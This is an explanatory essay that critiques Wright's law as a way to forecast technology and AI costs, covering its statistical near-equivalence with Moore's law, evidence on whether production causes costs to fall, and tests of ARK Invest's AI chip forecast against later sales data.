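# Limits and critiques of Wright's law for forecasting AI costs and progress

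## What Wright's law says and why data rarely separate it from Moore's law

Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made of a product doubles. The law is named after Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, who published the underlying graphs in 1936. To find out how quantity production would affect the cost of aeroplanes, Wright plotted cost and its components against each aeroplane's place in the production sequence. The curves dropped steeply at first and then flattened out, and they became straight lines on logarithmic scales. His evidence was thin by later standards. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of bomber production in the Second World War, points out that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aeroplanes and the other fewer than 40.

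The early aircraft studies suggested a fall of about 20% per doubling, and later researchers fitted the same kind of line to shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group extended the idea from labour and other inputs to total unit cost. It coined the term "experience curve" for a plot of unit cost against cumulative production, the total number of units made to date.

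Analysts, including the investment firm ARK Invest, have since applied the law to AI chips. These chips supply compute, the computing operations needed to train or run an AI system. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit data, and inference means running the finished model. Developers usually meter and price inference by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

### The formula and what people use it for

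Let C be the cost of a unit and X the cumulative production so far. Wright's law is then

C = C₁ × X^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is the experience exponent. Doubling X multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%. A product that costs $100 after 1,000 units would cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and about $51 after 8,000. Note that each step takes twice as many units as the one before. A factory with constant output would wait twice as long for each further 20%, and only an industry whose output keeps growing will see its costs fall at a steady annual pace.

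A steady annual pace is what the main rival hypothesis assumes from the start. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially, and forecasters have stretched the observation into a general rule: the unit cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. In symbols,

C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

where t is time in years, C₀ the cost at the start and m the annual rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this generalised Moore's law on 53 technologies and found that many of them follow it, each at its own rate. The formula has no production term. Cost falls at the rate m whether the industry makes a thousand units a year or a million.

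How much the difference matters depends on how the curve is used. A historian describing the past needs only a good fit. An investor making a forecast needs the old pattern of growth to continue, but doesn't need to know why it held. A government estimating how much cheaper solar panels would become if it subsidised a million extra roofs needs production to actually cause the fall in cost. If falling prices raised sales (reverse causality), or if an omitted variable such as research spending drove the decline, the curve would fit the past just as well, but the subsidy would lower costs less than the curve predicts.

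In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) regard the correlation between cost and cumulative production as well established but the causal relationship as not established.

### Sahal's identity

The reason why the two laws are so hard to tell apart is a short piece of algebra that Devendra Sahal published in 1979. Suppose that cost falls at a steady rate m and that cumulative production grows at a steady rate r:

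C = C₀ × e^(−mt) and X = X₀ × e^(rt)

The equation for production gives the time at which X reaches any given level, t = ln(X/X₀)/r. Substituting this into the equation for cost removes time altogether:

C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−m/r)

This is Wright's law, with b = m/r. The derivation doesn't assume that production affects cost. Two exponential trends, whatever their causes, always produce a perfect experience curve. Conversely, if Wright's law is true and cumulative production grows at the rate r, cost falls at the constant annual rate m = br, as under Moore's law. The two hypotheses then predict the same data, which statisticians call observational equivalence, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

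Real industries do not grow at perfectly steady rates, so how well the identity holds is an empirical matter. Lafond and colleagues estimated m, r and b separately for 51 products and technologies. Five of them show how close the match usually is, and where it loosens (all rates are logarithmic, so 0.121 means roughly 12% a year):

| Product | Fall in cost, m | Growth of cumulative production, r | m/r | Fitted b | Volatility of r |
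|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.122 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.380 | 0.133 |
| Ethylene | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.005 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.356 | 0.270 | 0.633 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.337 |

For transistors, solar modules and ethylene, the experience exponent can be calculated almost exactly from the two time trends alone. Laser diodes and wind turbines fit less well because their production grew in bursts, which could in principle separate the laws. If cost fell only with time, a year of unusually heavy production would bring no unusual fall in cost, and the fitted exponent would be below m/r. It is below m/r for both products, but the series cover only 12 and 19 years, and gaps of this size could easily be noise.

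Milk shows how a time trend can produce a strange exponent. Its fitted exponent of 2.59 implies a learning rate of 83%. Lafond and colleagues record an improvement of 2% a year, in a measure of performance because they had no unit cost, while cumulative production grows by 0.7% a year and takes about a century to double. The exponent is so large because a modest rate of improvement is divided by a tiny rate of growth. Part of the effect comes from the way they estimate production before the records begin, which lowers the growth rate of cumulative production for slow-growing products.

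### Why cumulative production is so smooth

Annual output in most industries swings a good deal with booms and slumps, but this does little to break the equivalence because Wright's law uses cumulative output, and summing removes most of the swings. If an industry's output has long grown by 10% a year, everything it made in earlier years amounts to about ten times this year's output, and a normal year adds 10% to the total. A slump that cuts this year's output by a fifth reduces that addition to 8%, so even a severe recession barely changes cumulative output.

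Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for this damping. If production grows at an average rate g with random variation from year to year, the variance of the growth of cumulative production is roughly the variance of production growth multiplied by tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For small values, tanh nearly equals its argument, so at g = 0.10 the multiplier is about 0.05. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, swings of 10 percentage points in production growth shrink to about 2.2 points in the growth of cumulative production. The approximation is rough for any single product, but their data show the damping. For beer, the standard deviation is 9.1 points for production growth and 1.6 for the growth of cumulative production. Damping is weaker when production grows fast, because recent output makes up more of the total; for solar modules,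 the figures are 20 and 13.

Putting both causes into one equation does not separate their effects if production grows steadily. Suppose cost falls at some rate h for reasons unconnected with the product's own output (an exogenous time trend) and falls further through experience. The total rate of decline is then m = h + br, where b is the experience exponent, and the data determine only the sum. If m is 0.12 and r is 0.30, three combinations fit the data perfectly: an exponent of 0.4 with no time trend, an exponent of 0.2 with a time trend of 0.06, and an exponent of zero with a time trend of 0.12. The implied learning rates are 24%, 13% and zero.

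### What the hindcasting tests found

Both laws are forms of trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster fits a curve to past data and extends it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, reports that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. The fairest way to compare methods is hindcasting, in which the researcher picks a past date, fits each rule only to the data available then, and scores its predictions against what happened next. A rule that overfits the earlier data will fail this test even if its fit looks excellent.

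Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected annual cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals and energy to computer hardware, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six rules: Wright's law; Moore's law; Wright's law with a one-year lag; Goddard's rule, which uses only annual output (a measure of economies of scale); a rule that combines annual and cumulative output; and a rule from the economist William Nordhaus that combines cumulative output with time.

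Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. At long horizons, errors grew somewhat more slowly under Wright's law, but Nagy and colleagues found that the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Differences in predictability between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the rules, so the size of a forecaster's errors usually depended more on the technology than on the choice of law. Goddard's rule did only somewhat worse over short horizons. The small gap is unsurprising because, as Mishina observed, annual and cumulative output tend to rise together, which makes the effects of scale and experience hard to separate in ordinary data.

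Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's combined rule from their final comparison because it fitted past data well but made large, inconsistent errors on new data, the usual sign of overfitting. The overfitting follows from the algebra of h + br. When many splits between time and experience fit almost equally well, noise in the data determines which one is chosen, and its forecasts go wrong as soon as growth changes.

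Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law again, using 51 technologies and a different statistical model. They related yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in experience, whereas earlier researchers had related the levels. They used changes because two series that both trend will correlate strongly even if they have nothing to do with each other. A standard diagnostic indicated this problem with the ordinary regression in about half of their cases. They then used windows of only six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead.

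Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's law, and their errors were highly correlated, so where one forecast too low a cost, the other generally did too. The margin was small even though Lafond and colleagues based the Wright's law forecasts on the actual future path of cumulative production, which no real forecaster has, and the Moore's law forecasts on past costs alone. This extra information helped little because the two laws are nearly equivalent when production grows smoothly, so knowing future production adds almost nothing to knowing the date. The near-tie is therefore not evidence against a causal effect of production, since the test had little power to detect one.

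One test with a different result is *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2023), a working paper first circulated in 2007. It fitted experience curves to 12 technologies and forecast their costs one to six doublings of cumulative production ahead. The forecasts showed little systematic bias on a logarithmic scale. Lafond and colleagues report that in the 2008 journal version, the experience curve was vastly superior to an exogenous time trend.

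The sample may explain some of the disagreement. It had only twelve technologies, and only four of them had enough data for forecasts of six doublings. One of those four was the laser diode, which is unusually informative because its production came in bursts. Even so, an unbiased cost forecast can be a poor basis for a budget. Alberth calculated the total extra spending needed to bring Brazilian ethanol down to the price of petrol. About 70% of that money had been spent before the fitted curve could estimate the total to within a factor of ten.

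The larger tests share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, and much of their data, so the 2017 paper is closer to a re-analysis than to an independent replication. The underlying database is also biased toward successful technologies, because its compilers drew heavily on experience curves that other researchers had already published, and people seldom publish a curve for a product that failed or never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues narrowed the sample further by starting from technologies with a significant rate of improvement and keeping only those whose production grew. Alberth acknowledges the same bias in the sample of 12 technologies, all of which had enjoyed some success.

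Such a sample can leave out histories like that of coal power. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs American costs back to 1882. The cost of building a coal plant, per unit of capacity, fell from 1902 until 1970, rose for the next twenty years, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. Because cumulative construction can only increase, an experience curve fitted in 1970 to nearly seventy years of supporting data would have wrongly predicted further declines, as would Moore's law.

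### Where the two laws part

Forecasters need to know how far off they may be as well as which rule to use. Lafond and colleagues derived the expected error of a forecast from Wright's law. Suppose that a forecaster estimates the experience exponent from n yearly changes and looks T years ahead. Let r be the average past growth of cumulative production, s its volatility, R its average growth over the forecast period, and σ² the variance of the yearly shocks to cost that experience does not explain. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is

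σ² × [T + (T²/n) × R²/(r² + s²)]

The standalone T represents future shocks, which accumulate each year. The rest comes from uncertainty about the slope, b. The forecast multiplies any error in b by all future growth in experience, so this part rises with the square of future growth relative to past growth.

With six years of data (n = 5), a ten-year horizon, and smooth production growth that continues at its past rate, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30, the same as for a Moore's law forecast. If production growth doubles, the slope part quadruples to 80 and the typical error rises by about 73%. Past volatility in production growth reduces the error by enlarging the denominator, because bursts and slumps allow a more precise estimate of the slope than the smooth growth that makes experience curves look tidy.

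If growth halves, the slope part shrinks to 5 and the forecast looks safer than before, but this is misleading because the formula assumes Wright's law is true and measures only the uncertainty about its slope. It ignores the possibility that cost could have been falling with time, as in Moore's law, which only a change in growth would reveal.

For solar modules, with an exponent of 0.38 and cumulative production growing at 0.318 a year, both Wright's law and Moore's law imply that cost falls by about 12% a year. If the growth rate halved, the decline would slow to about 6% a year under Wright's law but stay at 12% under Moore's law. After ten years, a module would cost 55% of its starting price under Wright's law and 30% under Moore's law. Forecasts of AI that rest on growing compute would diverge in much the same way if that growth slowed. Nagy and colleagues could not make this comparison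 on real products because their database contained too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth.

Solar power may eventually provide a case that separates the two laws. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at present growth rates wind and solar would provide all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. Using Moore's law, which extends the cost trend over time, they forecast a median solar electricity cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Using Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment, they forecast $12 to $15. They treat the choice between the two methods as an open question. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, so even after deployment slows, it might take many years to tell which law was right.

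## Does making more cause costs to fall?

An industry can have a perfect experience curve even if its firms learn nothing from production. In *How useful are learning curves, really?*, the economist Matt Clancy imagines a solar industry whose costs fall by 20% every two years for outside reasons, such as advances in basic science. Firms pass the savings on to buyers, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. In 1976 the industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels in total and is making 0.2 megawatts every two years. The first price cut raises output to 0.4 megawatts every two years, which brings cumulative production to 0.8 megawatts. The next raises output to 0.8 megawatts, which brings the total to 1.6, and cumulative production keeps doubling with each price cut. An analyst would find that cost falls by exactly 20% per doubling and might advise the government to subsidise panels, but the subsidy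 would not lower costs because production isn't what reduces them.

Sahal's identity implies that steadily falling costs and steadily growing production will together produce a Wright's law curve. Clancy's example adds a reason to expect the two trends together, because cheaper products sell more.

### How falling prices inflate the learning rate

In most industries, causation could run both ways at once. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what an analyst would then measure. The model assumes steady growth, so output and cumulative production grow at the same rate r, and it assumes that prices fall at the same rate m as costs. It has one equation for cost and one for demand:

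m = h + br

r = z + em

As before, h is the exogenous time trend and b is the true experience exponent. The elasticity e is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price, and z is the rate at which demand would grow if the price stayed constant, for instance because population and incomes rise.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives m = h + b(z + em), or m(1 − eb) = h + bz. Substituting the other way gives r(1 − eb) = z + eh. The slope of the experience curve is m/r, and the factor (1 − eb) cancels:

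measured slope = (h + bz) / (z + eh)

Suppose that costs fall by 1% a year for outside reasons (h = 0.01), demand grows by 4% a year at constant prices (z = 0.04), and the elasticity is 1. If experience has no effect, the measured exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so a true learning rate of 16% is measured as 24%.

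The measured slope minus the true exponent is h(1 − eb)/(z + eh). If the time trend h is positive, the bias is upward whenever eb is below 1. (The 2009 working paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, though its numerical examples are right.) For an exponent b of 0.25, the condition holds at any elasticity e below 4. If eb reached 1, each price cut would raise sales enough to cause another cut just as large, and the model would have no steady growth path. So whenever the model has a steady growth path and costs fall partly for reasons other than learning, the experience curve overstates learning.

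If demand grows only because prices fall (z = 0), the measured slope is 1/e, whatever the true value of b. Clancy's industry is an example. A 20% price cut that doubles sales implies an elasticity e of about 3.1, and 1/3.1 is 0.32, the exponent for a 20% learning rate. The slope therefore measures how buyers respond to prices, even though it looks like learning. If demand does not respond to price (e = 0), the slope is b + h/z, which is still too high because it includes the time trend. A convincing test therefore needs demand that does not respond to cost and production that does not grow smoothly over time.

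Analysts cannot recover the size of the learning effect from data on broad industries that grew fairly steadily for decades. For the American business sector from 1948 to 2007, Nordhaus estimated a learning exponent of 0.278 using experience alone. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with each doubling of cumulative output. Nordhaus then estimated exponents for 34 industries, from farms to computer manufacturing, with and without a time trend. Without one, only four fell in the plausible range of 0 to 0.5, and the median was 1.16. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.009, so an industry's exponent in one set gave practically no information about its exponent in the other. These results do not rule out a learning effect.

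Mistaking the effect of time for learning matters most in models that choose between technologies. A model that includes learning assumes that making an extra solar panel today lowers the cost of later ones, and it subtracts that saving from the panel's cost. Nordhaus calculated that if costs fall only because time passes, a model with a learning exponent of 0.2 would understate the full cost of another unit by 39% to 51% at a discount rate of 5%. The model would also favour whichever technology had the most exaggerated learning rate.

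### What else could lower costs

The time trend h stands for many possible causes, and some of them, such as research and development (R&D), rise with output closely enough for an analyst to mistake them for experience. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a study of a large chemicals producer by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000). Costs followed production experience most closely in the products for which the company had run R&D projects to improve the manufacturing process. Funk and Magee (2014) found that some technologies improve a good deal before anyone produces them commercially, so production experience cannot explain those early improvements.

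The evidence on R&D is mixed. In a 2007 study of renewable energy, Söderholm and Sundqvist found that adding a time trend could greatly change the experience exponent. When their model included R&D, however, the exponent stayed fairly stable, and the time trend tended to absorb the effect of R&D instead. R&D in their data therefore seems to have been more closely correlated with time than with production.

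Increased capital may also explain falling costs. During the Second World War, American shipyards needed fewer and fewer hours of labour to build each Liberty cargo ship, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the improvement to learning. Thompson later assembled better data on the yards' equipment and found that the earlier work had greatly overestimated learning, and that labour productivity had risen mostly because workers had more capital.

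Large plants can also lower the cost of each unit without any learning, by spreading fixed costs over more units. This matters a great deal for chips because a new factory costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). An industry may also benefit from knowledge developed elsewhere, such as a better machine tool or a new material. Its cumulative production would rise over the same years, so the borrowed improvement would appear as learning on the experience curve.

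On R&D, defenders of experience curves can reasonably reply that production may prompt the research. A company with large sales has more money to spend on R&D and more to gain from a cheaper process. Sinclair and colleagues made a version of this argument themselves. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, apply it to electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. One type needs platinum and iridium, and they argue that manufacturers are unlikely to develop cheaper substitutes unless that type keeps selling. They cite the history of solar modules, where firms paid for research out of sales revenue.

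If this is right, production lowers costs partly through R&D, and an analyst who controls for R&D will underestimate the effect of production. A government deciding whether to subsidise a product should count the whole effect, including any research that the extra sales pay for. But research that a public laboratory would have done anyway belongs in the time trend. Either situation can produce the same correlation between output, R&D and cost. To distinguish them, an analyst needs to know how R&D and costs respond when production changes for an unrelated reason.

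### The Second World War as a natural experiment

In Clancy's ideal experiment, researchers would choose technologies at random, expand their production enormously, later cut some of them back to a trickle, and compare their costs with those of other technologies. American military production in the Second World War came fairly close. Orders depended mainly on battlefield needs. Price was among the government's criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 it had been dropped and speed of delivery came first. Production also rose quickly, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output did not rise steadily over time.

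Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three datasets from the period. One has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft but also for ships and vehicles. Another has the unit costs of 523 military products at an early and a late date. The last has ten indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department, of which they used seven in the main regressions. Their exponents imply the following learning rates:

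| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate, experience only | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of fall due to time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 10 indices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In all three datasets, the learning rate falls once the regression includes a time trend, as Nordhaus's model predicts, but it does not fall to zero. Monthly output had little effect after controlling for time and experience, which counts against economies of scale as the main explanation. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

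This is the best broad evidence that production lowers costs, but parts of it are fragile. In their online appendix, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) allowed each series to have its own time trend. The result for labour hours barely changed. The estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the margin of error included the original estimate. They also had to estimate how much of each product American industry had made before the war. An error of a factor of two in these estimates would not change the main conclusion, but if they were twenty times too high, time alone would explain the entire fall in contract prices.

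The study has no product-level data on R&D, so its estimate of the experience effect includes the effect of any research that grew along with production. Most factories were mass-producing fixed designs, whereas an experience curve for solar panels or chips covers many successive designs. The results also varied widely between products. The Quartermaster Corps bought ordinary goods such as clothing, and its contract prices rose during the war. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer left those prices out of the main regressions.

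In a study of the B-17 bomber, however, Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. At Boeing's Seattle plant, productivity stopped improving when production slowed, even though cumulative output was still rising. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find this pattern across their data. In one of their counterexamples, Ford's M-20 armoured car, output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle continued to fall.

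A more serious objection is that officials chose which factories would build the bombers, even if battlefield needs determined how many the country ordered. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows that the aircraft plants with the highest cumulative output by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. Some of the apparent learning therefore reflects orders going to plants that were good at making aircraft. This particularly weakens the evidence from the labour-hours dataset, because 124 of its 152 series come from aircraft plants. That dataset also shows the largest and most stable experience effect. The contract-price indices are less exposed to the problem because they cover whole branches of the War Department, but their results depend most on the choice of model.

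Ilzetzki dealt with the problem by predicting demand for each plant's aircraft from the output of all other plants making the same broad type. For example, when military planners realised that bombers needed escorts, orders for fighters rose for reasons unrelated to any one factory's efficiency. An extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain remained after Ilzetzki accounted for factory floor space, investment in equipment and the number of shifts, so extra machines and longer running hours do not fully explain it.

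This is stronger evidence that demand raises productivity, but it gives less support to Wright's law itself. Current and cumulative output moved together so closely that Ilzetzki could not cleanly separate the effects of scale and experience. With current output held constant, the effect of extra experience soon faded, which might mean that scale caused the gains or that plants forgot much of what they had learned. The gains were also much larger in plants already working near capacity. Those plants switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. If the benefit of another order depends on how close a factory is to capacity, a single learning rate per doubling will poorly predict what a subsidy would achieve.

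### Watching a factory learn

A study of a single car assembly plant shows more clearly what workers and managers learn. Levitt, List and Syverson followed the plant for a year after it had reorganised its workforce into teams and begun making a redesigned vehicle. According to Clancy, they measured defects per car instead of cost. Defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, forming a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

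The records also show where some of the improvements came from. Two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted together badly. Staff traced the fault to variation in a moulded plastic component, and a small change to the plastic's chemistry fixed it. An interior part was not always bolted down tightly enough, so managers changed the assembly procedure and had other workers check the bolt. A second shift started midway through the year after a week of training, and its defect rate on the first full day matched that of the experienced shift. The knowledge was evidently more in the plant's procedures and equipment than in individual workers' skills.

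Outside progress is an unlikely explanation here, because the study lasted only a year and the plant made no major change to its production technology. But time and experience can be hard to separate even in one factory. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that when Levitt and colleagues used weekly data, experience and the time trend had effects in opposite directions. This problem went away with the larger set of daily data. The study also covers only one plant, in the early months of a new model, when there are many faults to find.

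In theory, tinkering of this kind can produce a whole experience curve. Clancy describes a model by Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell in which a firm makes the same amount every period and occasionally changes one of the 100 steps in its production process, keeping the change only if overall productivity improves. Progress does not follow Wright's law if the steps are independent, but it looks much like an experience curve for most of the technology's life if each change also affects four other steps. Early on, one change can improve several steps at once, while later an improvement to one step tends to spoil others that already work well. Reverse causality cannot explain the curve, because output never changes. But constant output also makes cumulative production proportional to time, so the model does not show whether a firm that made twice as much would run twice as many experiments.

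### Learning in chip factories

For AI hardware, the most relevant evidence comes from chip production, where estimates of how much firms learn from experience vary widely. A 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow examined DRAM, the main working memory in computers. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, it found that firms learned a good deal from their foreign competitors' production, but that experience with one generation of chips helped with another in only two of seven cases.

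In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues studied foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. They inferred production costs from prices, using confidential industry data for 2004 to 2019 and a model of supply and demand. Their February 2026 revision reports a learning rate of around 22%, close to what people in the industry have long believed. They found learning within each foundry and product, between technologies in the same foundry, and across national borders.

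In *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summarised an earlier version as finding a learning rate of only 3.4% for a firm working with one generation of manufacturing technology. Including what the firm learned from its other generations raised this to 4.7%. After ten doublings of production, a learning rate of 3.4% would reduce cost by 29%, compared with 92% for a rate of 22%.

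Much of the difference may depend on whose production counts as experience. Goldberg and colleagues say in the revision that the learning effects look much smaller if they ignore spillovers between countries. They cannot identify the source of these spillovers but suggest that customers and equipment suppliers carry knowledge from one foundry to another, and that firms also acquire it through licensing, foreign investment and hiring.

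Worldwide cumulative production rises more smoothly than any one factory's, so it is harder to distinguish from a time trend. If an equipment maker develops a better machine and sells it to every foundry, costs will fall everywhere at about the same time, which could look like foundries learning from one another. *Industrial Policy in Chips*, a 2025 presentation by Goldberg et al., points to latecomers entering the market at low prices, using the example of Taiwanese and Chinese wafers of an older chip generation. Such low prices would fit cross-border learning, but a latecomer has to match the going price whatever its costs are.

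In a related paper, *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues also report learning across production technologies. They conclude from foundry prices that learning amplifies the effect of national subsidies, while international competition for buyers such as the AI chip designer NVIDIA weakens that effect.

Even a reliable learning rate for foundries would account for only part of the fall in the cost of computing. It would describe how much the cost of making a wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from, falls as production grows. Computing also gets cheaper because each new generation fits more transistors onto a wafer, which depends heavily on R&D. The DRAM results suggest that experience with one generation often helps little with the next.

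## Do AI chips and AI software follow an experience curve?

Wafers are an awkward unit for forecasting AI, so ARK Invest (2022) fitted an experience curve to computing performance instead. It compared five Nvidia data-centre chips, from the K80 of 2014 to the H100 of 2022, and measured performance in units of one K80. It estimated what each chip cost to buy and run for three years, then divided this by the chip's performance. The cost per unit fell from $11,408 to $59, or 48% a year. Using estimated production volumes, ARK put the learning rate at 37.5%, and it forecast that one K80's worth of performance would cost 5 cents in 2030.

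ARK's forecast assumes that cost will fall faster than it did from 2014 to 2022. Going from $59 to 5 cents in eight years means a fall of 59% a year, compared with 48% before. At a learning rate of 37.5%, that takes about 15 doublings of cumulative production, which would have to grow 3.7-fold every year. The same learning rate implies growth of only about 2.6-fold a year in the earlier period. If cost kept falling by 48% a year whatever the volume, as under the generalised Moore's law, a K80's worth of performance would cost about 31 cents in 2030. ARK's figure is lower because it assumes that faster growth in production will make cost fall faster.

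The 48% figure is sensitive to one chip, the H100. From 2014 to 2020, ARK's cost per unit fell by 38% a year. It then fell more than tenfold between the 2020 A100 and the H100, partly because the H100 can do arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while the A100 used 16-bit numbers.

### Testing the forecast on later sales

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated the price and performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Price-performance, the computing performance that one dollar of hardware buys, rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The cost of a given amount of performance therefore fell by about 33% a year (1 − 1/1.49). That is close to the 30% a year that ARK gave as the historical pace under Moore's law, although the cost of AI chip performance was supposed to be falling much faster than that.

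A comparison with ARK's learning rate also needs cumulative production. Multiplying the spending on each chip by its performance per dollar gives the amount of compute sold. If the compute sold in 2023 is 1 unit, buyers bought another 3.8 units in 2024 and 11.9 in 2025, so the running total rose from 1 to 4.8 and then to 16.7. The cost declines in the table compare how much compute an average dollar bought in the earlier and later years.

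| Period | Growth in cumulative compute | Doublings | Fall in cost | Fall per doubling | Fall in cost at ARK's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 19% | 9% | 66% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 48% | 30% | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 16.7-fold | 4.1 | 57% | 19% | 85% |

Over the two years, cost fell by about 19% per doubling, half of ARK's rate. Production grew at least as fast as ARK's forecast required, but the extra fall in cost did not happen. The individual years also fit Wright's law badly, because 2024 had more doublings than 2025 but a much smaller fall in cost.

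The reason is that most of the gains came from new designs. In 2024 buyers mostly bought more H100s, and in 2025 they switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Cumulative sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 grew about 4.8-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while their price fell by about 17% after inflation, or 8% per doubling of cumulative sales. The 8% is rough because Epoch AI used a single representative price for these chips each year, and competition from Blackwell may explain part of the fall. R&D, which produced the new designs, is the obvious omitted variable.

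The comparison could be unfair to ARK, partly because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023. Adding earlier chips to the total would mean fewer doublings and a higher learning rate. But the rate would reach 37.5% only if earlier sales equaled about five times all the compute sold in 2023. That is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2023, which is implausible for an industry that had been growing so fast.

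The difference in performance measures matters more. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, and ARK's unit includes that gain. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, which cancels it. Counting a further doubling in speed from lower precision for every chip sold in 2025 would give a learning rate of about 27%, still well below ARK's. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that developers had made most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, with common formats down from 32 bits to 8 or 4. So part of the improvement in ARK's historical curve came from gains that are mostly used up.

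ARK counted electricity and other running costs, whereas Epoch AI used purchase prices, which include Nvidia's profit margin. For Google and Amazon, which have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, Epoch AI used the lower cost of procuring them from manufacturers. A shift in spending towards these chips would therefore look like technical progress. The 19% is also based on only two annual changes, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast to 2030.

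### When prices rise with production

The memory shortage of 2026 shows how far prices can depart from an experience curve. According to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026), worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4%. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported that Micron, one of the three main suppliers, saw its average DRAM selling price rise by just over 60% in a single quarter. Cumulative production grew throughout, so any experience curve fitted to memory prices would have predicted falling prices.

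Wright's law concerns cost, and its defenders can fairly say that most of the price increase went into profit. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, had a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter. But a company planning to buy compute still has to pay the price, including whatever margin a shortage allows.

These numbers overstate how directly AI chips were affected. The most expensive component of an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised kind of DRAM. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reported that this memory was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Counterpoint expected its price to rise sharply in 2027.

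### What would count as a unit of AI software?

An experience curve requires a unit that stays the same over time, a cost of producing one more unit, and know-how that grows as producers make more units. Chips can at least be counted, but all three requirements are hard to apply to AI software.

An experience curve for AI could treat each training run as one unit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The cost per run rises because each run produces a larger and better model than the last. A plot of cost against the number of runs would therefore slope upwards, and it would not show whether developers were learning.

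Tokens are easier to count, and customers pay for them. But a token from a small model is a different product from a token from a leading model. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of a million input tokens ranged from $0.01 to $150 in March 2026. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use many more tokens per answer, so an answer can become more expensive even when the price per token falls.

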